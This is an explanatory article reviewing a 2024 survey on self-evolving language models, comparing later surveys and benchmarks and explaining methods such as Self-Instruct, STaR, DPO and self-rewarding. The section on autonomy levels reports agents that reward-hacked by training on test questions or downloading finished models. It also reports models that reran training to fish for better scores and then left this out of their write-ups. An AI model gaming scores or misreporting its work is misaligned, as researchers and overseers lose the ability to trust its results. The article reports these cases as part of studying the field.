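# "A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models" (Tao et al., 2024)

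## What the survey is and how it describes the self-improvement loop

"A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models" reviews methods that let a language model improve using material it generates itself. Zhengwei Tao and nine co-authors at Peking University, Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University posted the first version on 22 April 2024 and a revision on 3 June. They use "self-evolution" as a common name for work that had gone by many labels, from self-training to agent memory, and argue that all of it follows one cycle.

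A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and developers usually build one in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on prompts paired with good answers, which people have traditionally written. Then, in preference training, annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. Many developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the marked pairs directly.

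Fine-tuning and preference training require a lot of human labor. Tao and colleagues argue that human supervision is expensive and may limit performance as tasks grow harder and more varied, and that supervision from a stronger model has the same two problems. They cite AlphaZero as a precedent for learning without either kind of supervision. This DeepMind program reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. They hope language models can similarly learn from their own experience, and they present this approach as a possible route to superintelligence.

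AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for self-improving language models than it looks, because the rules of chess settle who won, so the system never had to judge a finished game itself. Running a program or checking a sum gives a language model a comparable test, but no rule settles whether an essay is good or advice is sound. Much of what follows depends on what a method uses to judge its outputs.

### The loop in the survey's notation

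Tao and colleagues divide each round into four phases: acquiring experience, refining it, updating the model and evaluating the result. "Experience" means a task, the model's solution to it and any feedback on that solution. They describe a round with seven equations, where $t$ is the round number and $M^t$ is the model in that round.

| Step | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (1) | $E = (A, D)$ | The aim pairs an ability with a direction of change. |
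| Tasks (2) | $T^t = f^T(E^t, M^t)$ | Given the aim, the model writes or selects tasks. |
| Solutions (3) | $Y^t = f^Y(T^t, E^t, M^t)$ | The model attempts them. |
| Feedback (4) | $F^t = f^F(T^t, Y^t, E^t, M^t; \mathrm{ENV})$ | The model or its environment judges the attempts. |
| Refinement (5) | $\tilde{T}^t, \tilde{Y}^t = f^R(T^t, Y^t, F^t, E^t, M^t)$ | Filtering and correction turn raw experience into better experience. |
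| Updating (6) | $M^{t+1} = f^U(\tilde{T}^t, \tilde{Y}^t, E^t, M^t)$ | The refined experience changes the model's parameters or its memory. |
| Evaluation (7) | $E^{t+1}, S^t = f^E(M^t, E^t, \mathrm{ENV})$ | A test yields a score and the aim of the next round. |

Equations 2 to 4 together make up the acquisition phase. The feedback step is optional, and some methods go straight from solutions to training.

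The functions are placeholders. Equation 5 doesn't specify how to filter, and nobody could derive from the seven lines whether a given loop will improve or ruin a model. The functions are useful for comparing methods, since two that look unrelated may differ in only one function. The notation also has some problems. Equation 7 evaluates $M^t$, although the update has just produced $M^{t+1}$. Equation 6 omits feedback, so read strictly, feedback affects the model only through the choice of what to keep or correct. This fits methods that filter and then fine-tune better than it fits reinforcement learning, where the update uses the score directly.

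ENV, the environment, stands for whatever lies outside the model and can respond to it, such as a code interpreter, a simulated world or another agent. It enters the equations at two points only, feedback and evaluation. (Some methods also draw on outside text when they write tasks, which equation 2 leaves implicit.)

The abilities in $A$ include following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, coding and role-play. For agents, meaning models that act through tools or in an environment, Tao and colleagues add planning, tool use, control of a physical body and communication. They name four directions for $D$:

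- improving performance;
- adapting to feedback, so that answers fit preferences or surroundings better;
- expanding the model's knowledge, for example with new scientific results;
- safety, ethics and reducing bias.

The survey's example of the safety direction is a model that checks its answers against a written constitution, corrects those that break it, and then trains on the corrections. The framework therefore includes safety from the start, but as one of four possible aims. The notation does not require a round aimed at accuracy to preserve the model's safety.

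### An invented round

Suppose that a model multiplies three-digit numbers unreliably (this example and its figures are invented). The objective combines an ability (arithmetic) with a direction (higher accuracy). The model writes 100 multiplication problems and attempts each one four times, producing 400 worked solutions. Feedback comes from a calculator, which marks 220 solutions right and 180 wrong. The model gets all four attempts right on 30 problems, two or three right on 40, and none right on the remaining 30.

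In the refinement stage that follows, a filter removes the 180 wrong solutions and keeps two correct ones for each of the 70 problems the model solved, 140 in all. For the 30 failed problems, the developers give the model the correct answer and have it try to write working that leads there, which it does for 10 of them. They fine-tune the model on the resulting 150 solutions and test it on 200 new problems. The new model solves 124, compared with 110 for the old one. Of the 76 remaining errors, 50 involve a number with a zero in the middle, so the developers make accuracy on such numbers the goal of the next round.

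Of the model's 150 training examples, 140 came from problems it could already solve at least half the time, and only 10 from problems it usually failed. Filtering for correctness skews the data toward easy problems, even when the checker is perfect. Errors also get through if the model judges its own solutions instead of having a calculator check them. If it approves every right answer and one in five wrong ones, 36 of the 256 approved solutions are wrong, or about 14%, and further training on them would teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

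### Evaluation

Evaluation is the last step of the round. In the equations, it produces the model's score, $S$, and sets the next objective, $E^{t+1}$. In the invented round, the score was the count of 124, and the next objective came from the discovery about zeros.

Tao and colleagues divide evaluation methods into quantitative and qualitative. Among the quantitative methods, they note that traditional automatic metrics work poorly on complex tasks, while human grading conflicts with the goal of a loop that runs by itself. Researchers have therefore turned to models as graders. Some use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several saved versions of a model. Others prompt a language model to assess answers, an approach often called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may compare two answers, grade one alone or grade it against a reference. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that such judges come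 close to human judgment, which would make large-scale evaluation cheap.

Qualitative evaluation looks for the reason behind a score. A model acting as a judge can explain its verdict. ChatEval has several models debate the strengths and weaknesses of an answer, and TRAN turns past errors into written rules that guide later attempts. These techniques mostly work on single answers, but setting the next objective requires a diagnosis of the whole model, such as finding that it fails on numbers with a zero in the middle. Tao et al. acknowledge that evaluation at the level of tasks or models still needs thorough study, and they call the entire evaluation phase "crucial yet underexplored".

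This concession is important, although it comes late in the paper, because without a reliable diagnosis, a person has to choose each new objective or the loop keeps the old one. The authors also note that fixed tests are a problem because a model with access to a search engine may find the questions. They would like benchmarks that change with the model, and point to Sotopia, a simulated social environment in which language models play the other characters.

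### Levels of autonomy

How much of the loop does the model run? Tao and colleagues distinguish three levels, and their formulas differ only in what the user supplies:

$$\text{Low: } \tilde{M} = \mathrm{Evol}^{L}(M, E, f^{\bullet}, \mathrm{ENV}) \quad (8)$$

$$\text{Medium: } \tilde{M} = \mathrm{Evol}^{M}(M, E, \mathrm{ENV}) \quad (9)$$

$$\text{High: } \tilde{M} = \mathrm{Evol}^{H}(M, \mathrm{ENV}) \quad (10)$$

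Here $f^{\bullet}$ stands for all the functions in the loop. At the low level, people set the objective and design every function, and the model only runs the procedure. At the medium level, people set the objective and the model builds the procedure. At the high level, the model also diagnoses its own weaknesses and sets its own objectives, which may change from round to round.

The authors judged that most methods in 2024 were at the low level. Their general equations fit these methods poorly, because a low-level method never changes its objective and so does not use the $E^{t+1}$ that equation 7 produces. The survey's full loop is closer to what the authors hoped for than to most of the papers they reviewed.

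By 2026 researchers could test the higher levels. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested something close to the medium level. An AI agent received a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor, with no starter code or training data. It could search the web and choose any training method. Across four small models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score to 23.2%, from 7.5% before the agent's training. The versions tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%.

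Even the gain from 7.5% overstates what the agents taught, because the same untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Part of what the models learned may have been little more than how to format an answer. The agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, where Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%. Progress was also quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

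Rank and colleagues found that some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. This is reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing the intended task better, and it arose in the step that the model takes over at the medium level. The setup also differs from the survey's scheme because the agent trained another, weaker model, whereas in equation 9 the model that does the work is the one that improves.

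The same difference applies to a case from July 2026, when OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had carried out the post-training (the stages after pretraining) of a smaller model, Luna, from a brief and loosely worded prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an OpenAI employee later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it to Luna and ran the job, which would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. People had designed nearly all of $f^{\bullet}$, so the case is closer to the low level than the headline implies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates no model in that family as "High" in AI self-improvement under the company's risk thresholds.

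The high level is more demanding because a model would have to devise training methods that suit its own weaknesses. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent such self-evolution methods. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, cut them off from the internet and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. It measured the results against self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

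Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% at equal running time because it slowed training considerably. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match SDPO's result, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

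Strictly speaking, the Epoch test does not reach the high level, because people chose the objective. This makes the result more significant, because a model that cannot invent a good method for a goal set by others is unlikely to succeed when it must also find the goal. But the test covers only one innovation, and Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

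Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, gives a more optimistic account. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited it with the faster pace of releases, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. In these accounts, the phrase refers to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, although it suggests equation 10. According to Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, as cited by The News International, AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

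The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested whether a model can carry out a research project alone, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about models that speed up a project people run. The survey's scale has no level for the second case. In its formulas, either the user or the model supplies $f^{\bullet}$, whereas at Google both do, change by change.

### How later surveys redraw the loop

Two later surveys define the subject differently. Tao and colleagues describe updates to a model $M$, whereas *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) covers updates to a whole agent system: the underlying models, their prompts and memory, their tools, and the architecture that connects them. Gao and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the agent's own experience, addresses the agent's particular limitations, and persists so that it alters later behavior.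 The agent must also have some means of starting its own exploration or learning.

These conditions exclude what Gao and colleagues call static pipelines, where the generated data would be the same whatever the agent had done before. Their example is ordinary distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Applied strictly, the conditions would also exclude some methods that Tao and colleagues include. Self-Instruct, in which a model expands a few human-written tasks into many, need not respond to the model's particular failures. A model that revises an answer once but does not retain the revision fails the persistence condition. But Gao and colleagues do not apply their conditions strictly, and place methods on a range from "proto-evolution", which includes simple iterated bootstrapping, to "strong self-evolution", in which the system diagnoses and rebuilds itself. The strong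 end is close to Tao's high level, and both groups regard it as an aspiration.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement more broadly. They require autonomy (no continuing human annotation or correction) and continuity (each round builds on the last). The loop may use teacher models and outside verifiers as long as it runs without people. It has five parts: data acquisition, data selection, model optimization, inference refinement and autonomous evaluation. Data acquisition includes choosing pretraining text from the web. One system they describe uses a model-based score to choose which pages to fetch, and reaches over 95% of the best achievable pretraining performance while visiting 21% of the pages.

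Data selection is largely what Tao and colleagues call filtering, but Yang and colleagues make it a separate phase. Inference refinement, the bigger change, covers search and self-correction while the model answers, without updating its parameters. Tao and colleagues discuss self-correction too, but mainly as a way to clean up experience before an update. Yang and colleagues also expand evaluation, which Tao and colleagues found underexplored, from the last step of a round into a layer that monitors the data, the model and the outputs throughout.

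Tao and colleagues give agents a section of their main table of methods, and they count a change to a model's memory as an update just as much as a change to its parameters. Both later surveys make the 2024 survey sound narrower than this. Gao and colleagues cite it as a study of language models as opposed to agents. Yang and colleagues cite it as a study of "policy-level self-evolution" through self-training and reinforcement learning, where the policy is the model's way of choosing its outputs.

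## How a model writes, filters and corrects its own training data

Many of the methods in the survey concern acquisition and refinement, the first two phases of the loop. Tao and colleagues sort tasks by their origin. Some methods draw on outside knowledge, such as SciGLM, which derives questions from scientific texts. In others, such as Self-Instruct, the model invents new tasks. A third group selects tasks from a large existing pool. DiverseEvol, for example, keeps the training set varied by picking the examples that stand out most in the model's numerical representation of the data.

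Tao and colleagues divide methods for generating solutions into positive and negative. Positive methods aim for good answers, for example by having the model reason step by step. Negative methods collect bad answers for the model to learn to avoid. RLCD produces both halves of a preference pair by giving the model two versions of an instruction, one encouraging good behavior and the other bad. The labels describe what a method aims to produce, because even step-by-step reasoning can end in a wrong answer, although Tao and colleagues say they divide the methods by whether the solutions are correct.

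Feedback comes from the model itself or from its environment. In Self-Refine, a model comments on its own answer and then rewrites it. In Self-Debugging, it receives the results of running its code on test cases. Tao and colleagues call environmental feedback precise, but they count other language models as part of the environment, and those can make the same mistakes as the model they are correcting.

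The survey divides the filters used in refinement into those that use an outside metric and those that don't. This obscures a more important difference between filters that test for correctness and filters that test for novelty. The metric-based group includes both ReST-EM, which keeps only correct solutions, and Self-Instruct, whose main filter measures how much a new instruction resembles the old ones and would therefore accept a wrong answer.

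### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions with very little human writing. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example.
2. They prompted the model with eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and it continued with new ones.
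3. The model decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible labels. The prompt for this contained 31 seed instructions as examples.
4. The model wrote inputs and outputs. For classification tasks it started from the label and wrote an input to fit, because otherwise the inputs clustered on one label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
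5. A filter admitted an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores the overlap of two texts from 0 to 1, using the longest series of words that they share in the same order. Other rules removed duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and identical inputs with different outputs.
6. After many repetitions, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results.

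With GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, this method produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, or about 300 instructions per seed. Wang and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned model on 119 unseen tasks, scoring its answers from 0 to 100 by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

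The 33-point gain is less impressive than it sounds because the starting score was so low. Untuned GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to keep generating text when it should have stopped. T5-LM, a pretrained model one-sixteenth the size that also had no instruction training, scored 25.7. Much of what GPT-3 learned was probably to give an answer and then stop. When the researchers also trained on the benchmark's own human-labeled tasks, the self-generated data raised the score by only 2.1 points, from 49.5 to 51.6.

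The data also contained many errors. One author checked 200 random instructions, with one example each, and judged that 92% described a valid task and 79% had a suitable input. Only 58% had an acceptable output, and 54% were valid in every respect. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct. Such examples may be good enough to teach a model to follow instructions, but they would be poor training data for arithmetic.

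### Keeping the answers on which the model agrees

A filter for correctness needs some stand-in for the right answer when nobody supplies one. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used agreement. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the questions from several training sets without the answers, and sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each. If $y_{ik}$ is the final answer of chain $k$ to question $i$, the method selects

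$$\tilde{y}_i = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{32} \mathbb{1}(y = y_{ik}),$$

which is simply the most common answer. It keeps every chain that reached this answer, right or wrong, and fine-tunes the model on them.

Huang, Gu and colleagues found that the more reasoning chains agreed on an answer, the more likely it was to be correct. This limits the damage from mistakes, because every chain in the majority adds a solution to the training data and wrong majorities tend to be smaller. For example, a wrong majority of nine chains adds nine solutions, compared with 30 from a correct majority of 30.

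On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training raised the model's single-answer accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5%. Before this training, the model already reached 74.4% by voting over 32 answers, so it mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. It also improved somewhat beyond that, reaching 82.1% with voting after training. People still supplied the questions and a handful of worked examples. When the model wrote its own questions from ten real ones, single-answer accuracy reached only 66.2%.

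Among later methods, ScPO pairs the most popular answer with the least popular one for DPO, and TTRL uses the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that majority voting works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Majority voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, because the filter then selects the mistake.

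*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby et al., 2026) measured how far a model can improve using its own judgment. It used puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The puzzles get harder as the number of people grows. The researchers had the model judge each of its solutions several times, instead of counting matching answers. They labelled a solution good or bad only if enough of the verdicts agreed, and then trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO.

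The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after training only on puzzles with two or three people.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% |
| One round on true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |
| One round on its own verdicts, then one on true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% |

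The model's accuracy on the largest puzzles roughly doubled although it had never trained on them, so some of what it learned carried over. Accuracy then stalled, and no variant without true answers exceeded 20.8%, even with a third round or with training on four- and five-person puzzles. A single round on true answers did little better. Accuracy reached 30.2% only when the model trained on true answers after a round of self-training.

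Qi and colleagues also found that self-training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on its first attempt but barely changed how many puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. As with PaLM, self-training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

A larger model, with 12B parameters, did better in another variant, in which the model criticized and revised its own solutions. Qi and colleagues paired solutions it judged wrong with revisions it judged right. Training on these pairs raised its average accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when it trained on true answers. The comparison slightly favors self-training because it allows only one round on true answers, and the 4B model benefited most from true answers in a second round. A 1B model gained nothing from revision. Gains were also small when the training questions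 included proofs and other problems without a checkable answer, with the 4B model improving by 1.6 points on MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems. Qi and colleagues leave open whether models above 12B would close the gap with training on true answers.

### Correcting with an answer key or a written principle

Even a good filter yields no training examples from problems the model never solves. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the remedy used in the invented round, which is to give the model the right answer. The method starts with GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters), a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of written reasoning (rationales). The model answers every question with a rationale, and the method keeps the rationales that lead to the right answer. The model then retries the questions it got wrong, with the right answer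 as a hint.

If the new rationale reaches the right answer, the researchers remove the hint and add the rationale to the training data, as if the model had produced it without help. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on the whole collection and use the resulting model to generate the next collection. They start from the original model each time to avoid overfitting, and stop when accuracy levels off.

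On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5% accuracy. This was 12.5 points higher than training GPT-J to give answers without reasoning, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. But the method never checks the reasoning. Each question has five options, so bad reasoning will fairly often lead to the right answer, and a model that already has the answer can write a justification to fit it. The model was also not entirely self-taught, because people had supplied the answers to all 9,741 training questions.

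There is no answer key for whether a reply is harmful, so two other methods use written principles. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method behind the survey's example of safety training, the model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers. Self-Align applies them earlier, to guide the model while it writes its answer. It also has the model generate tasks on 20 topics, including science and law, to add variety, and then filters the results.

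Tao and colleagues classify Constitutional AI under correction and Self-Align under positive solutions. In both methods, people write the principles and the model judges whether an answer meets them. In Self-Align, people also choose the topics. Constitutional AI therefore depends on the model's ability to recognize and repair its own faults, whereas STaR has an external check in its answer key.

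### Whether models can correct themselves

Tao and colleagues report mixed results on whether models can correct themselves. They credit Huang et al. with observing self-correction in models above 22 billion parameters, and Ganguli et al. with finding that models struggle to correct their reasoning without external feedback. Their reference list shows that they swapped the two citations. The 22-billion figure comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), and the negative finding comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The latter group is different from Huang, Gu and colleagues, who used the majority vote.

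Even with the names corrected, the two groups' results do not conflict, because they tested different things. Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. Earlier studies reported gains from revision, but they used the true answers to decide when to stop. This method keeps every right answer and retries every wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%.

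Ganguli and colleagues added an instruction to the question, asking for an answer free of bias and stereotypes. In one condition, the model also reasoned about how to comply before it answered. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the instruction and reasoning together cut a measure of stereotype bias by 84%. The model had no first answer to revise, so "self-correction" is a misleading name for what is closer to following instructions.

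Unlike a request to check one's work, the instruction also names the fault to avoid, and the model has learned from human text what stereotypes look like. A model asked to check a calculation does not know whether it contains a mistake, or where, and the request itself may push the model to change a correct answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction: models can tell when a response is inappropriate but may miss errors in their own reasoning. This gives some support to Constitutional AI, though following a norm from the start differs from spotting a breach afterwards. Naming the fault can also lead a model to overcorrect. In a test about law school admissions, the largest model favored white students by 3% without the instruction, and Black students by 7% with the instruction and reasoning.

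*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes the moral finding, arguing that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. The title of *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) suggests that the size threshold is also in doubt.

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the general claim that models cannot correct themselves hard to defend for reasoning as well. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models, even those without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors before finishing the answer.

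How much a model gains from revising its own answers depends heavily on the type of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on a task that is hard to solve but easy to check, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, but on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions it fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

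The starting accuracy matters too, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows with a simple formula. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and revision makes 2% of those answers wrong, it must correct more than 38% of its wrong answers to raise its accuracy. Across 29 open-weight models, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Revision can also make many right answers wrong even when overall accuracy rises. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, although revision made 19.1% of its initially correct answers wrong.

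Training can improve self-correction, and a method called SCoRe does so with reinforcement learning. But *AhaPro* (2026), a study from November, summarizes earlier work as showing that self-correction is unreliable without external feedback. Revision works best where answers are easy to check, and on many of those tasks a program could do the checking instead, which makes a model's own revisions less useful as training data.

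## How the model is updated: self-rewarding, self-play and memory

After collecting and filtering examples, a method uses them to update the model. Self-Instruct and STaR do this by supervised fine-tuning on the examples they keep. Preference training uses both the kept and the rejected answers, because the rejected ones show how the model goes wrong.

Tao and colleagues say little about preference training as a way to update a model. Their chapter on updating mostly covers how to prevent forgetting. They put the two best-known iterative preference methods, Self-Rewarding and SPIN, under acquisition, among the "contrastive" ways to collect negative solutions. This placement reflects where the losing answers come from, but it leaves repeated preference optimization without its own category.

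### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from training with a reward model, which also penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point. They showed that the best model under this procedure determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so training needs only the probabilities that the language model assigns before and after the change. The loss for one pair is

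$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d(y_w)-\beta\,d(y_l)\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

and training lowers its average over all the preference pairs.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training.
- $p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model before training.
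- $d(y)$, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the answer likelier and negative if it has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift from the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97, and training on the pair would push the model harder toward ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one.

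The DPO formula does not test whether the preferred answer is actually better. Rafailov and colleagues used a fixed set of human preferences. In iterative DPO, the model from one round writes the answers for the next, so each new batch needs its own preference labels.

### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model do the labeling. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they took answers that people had ranked, had a model score them with a justification, and kept the scores that matched the human ranking. Each round then had five steps:

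1. A separate fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the manner of Self-Instruct.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning on the seed data as the first of three iterations. The table shows the improvement from the two rounds of self-rewarding that followed. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

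| Model | Trained on | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | Seed data | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| $M_2$ | 3,964 self-scored pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 6,942 self-scored pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The last model beat Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on this leaderboard, although all these systems are now long out of date. Yuan and colleagues stress that the judge improved along with the answers, whereas a frozen reward model cannot improve. But self-training raised the judge's agreement with human rankings by only three points, after the judging examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%.

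The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and longer answers tend to get better ratings. The researchers' own preferences agreed with GPT-4's in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though people may also favor longer answers. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were slight, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They did not evaluate safety.

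In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the weakness in mathematics to scoring whole solutions. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step. They therefore have the model write six candidates for each step, compare them in pairs and continue from the best, and they train it with DPO on the best and worst.

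Three rounds raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7B model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72B model. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the 7B model's score from 51.9% to 53.1% and lowered the 72B model's from 57.1% to 55.8%. This advantage is less secure than the averages make it look, because about four-fifths of the 72B model's gain came from eight more correct answers on two short competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

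The large model judged with 95.6% accuracy both before and after the three rounds. It had learned to judge from the seed data. Zhang and colleagues built that data with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a public set of labeled reasoning steps, and with verdicts written by OpenAI's o1. The self-training therefore relied on judging ability that came from outside supervision.

### What the theory guarantees

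Tao and colleagues called for more theory about why self-evolution works. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026), which shares one author with the survey, proves guarantees for a simplified version of self-rewarding. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$, with no judge, so each round makes already likely answers more likely.

The proof assumes that the ideal result of each update is a model that training can reach. It also assumes that the probability of the model's favorite answer never falls below some $c>0$, and that this answer always leads the runner-up by a log-probability of at least $\gamma>0$. With $n$ samples per round and enough rounds,

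$$U\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{c\,n}}.$$

$U$ is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most probable answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The tolerance $\delta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Fu and colleagues also show that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas a single round from such a model can fail no matter which algorithm is used.

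The theorem limits how unsure the model is, but not how often it is wrong, so a model that is certain of false answers still satisfies it. The assumption about $c$ is also hard to meet for long answers. If the model's most likely answer has 200 tokens (pieces of text) and each has a 90% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Ignoring the other constants, the bound is then useless until $n$ exceeds a billion. Fu and colleagues leave full Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to future work.

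### SPIN: the human answer always wins

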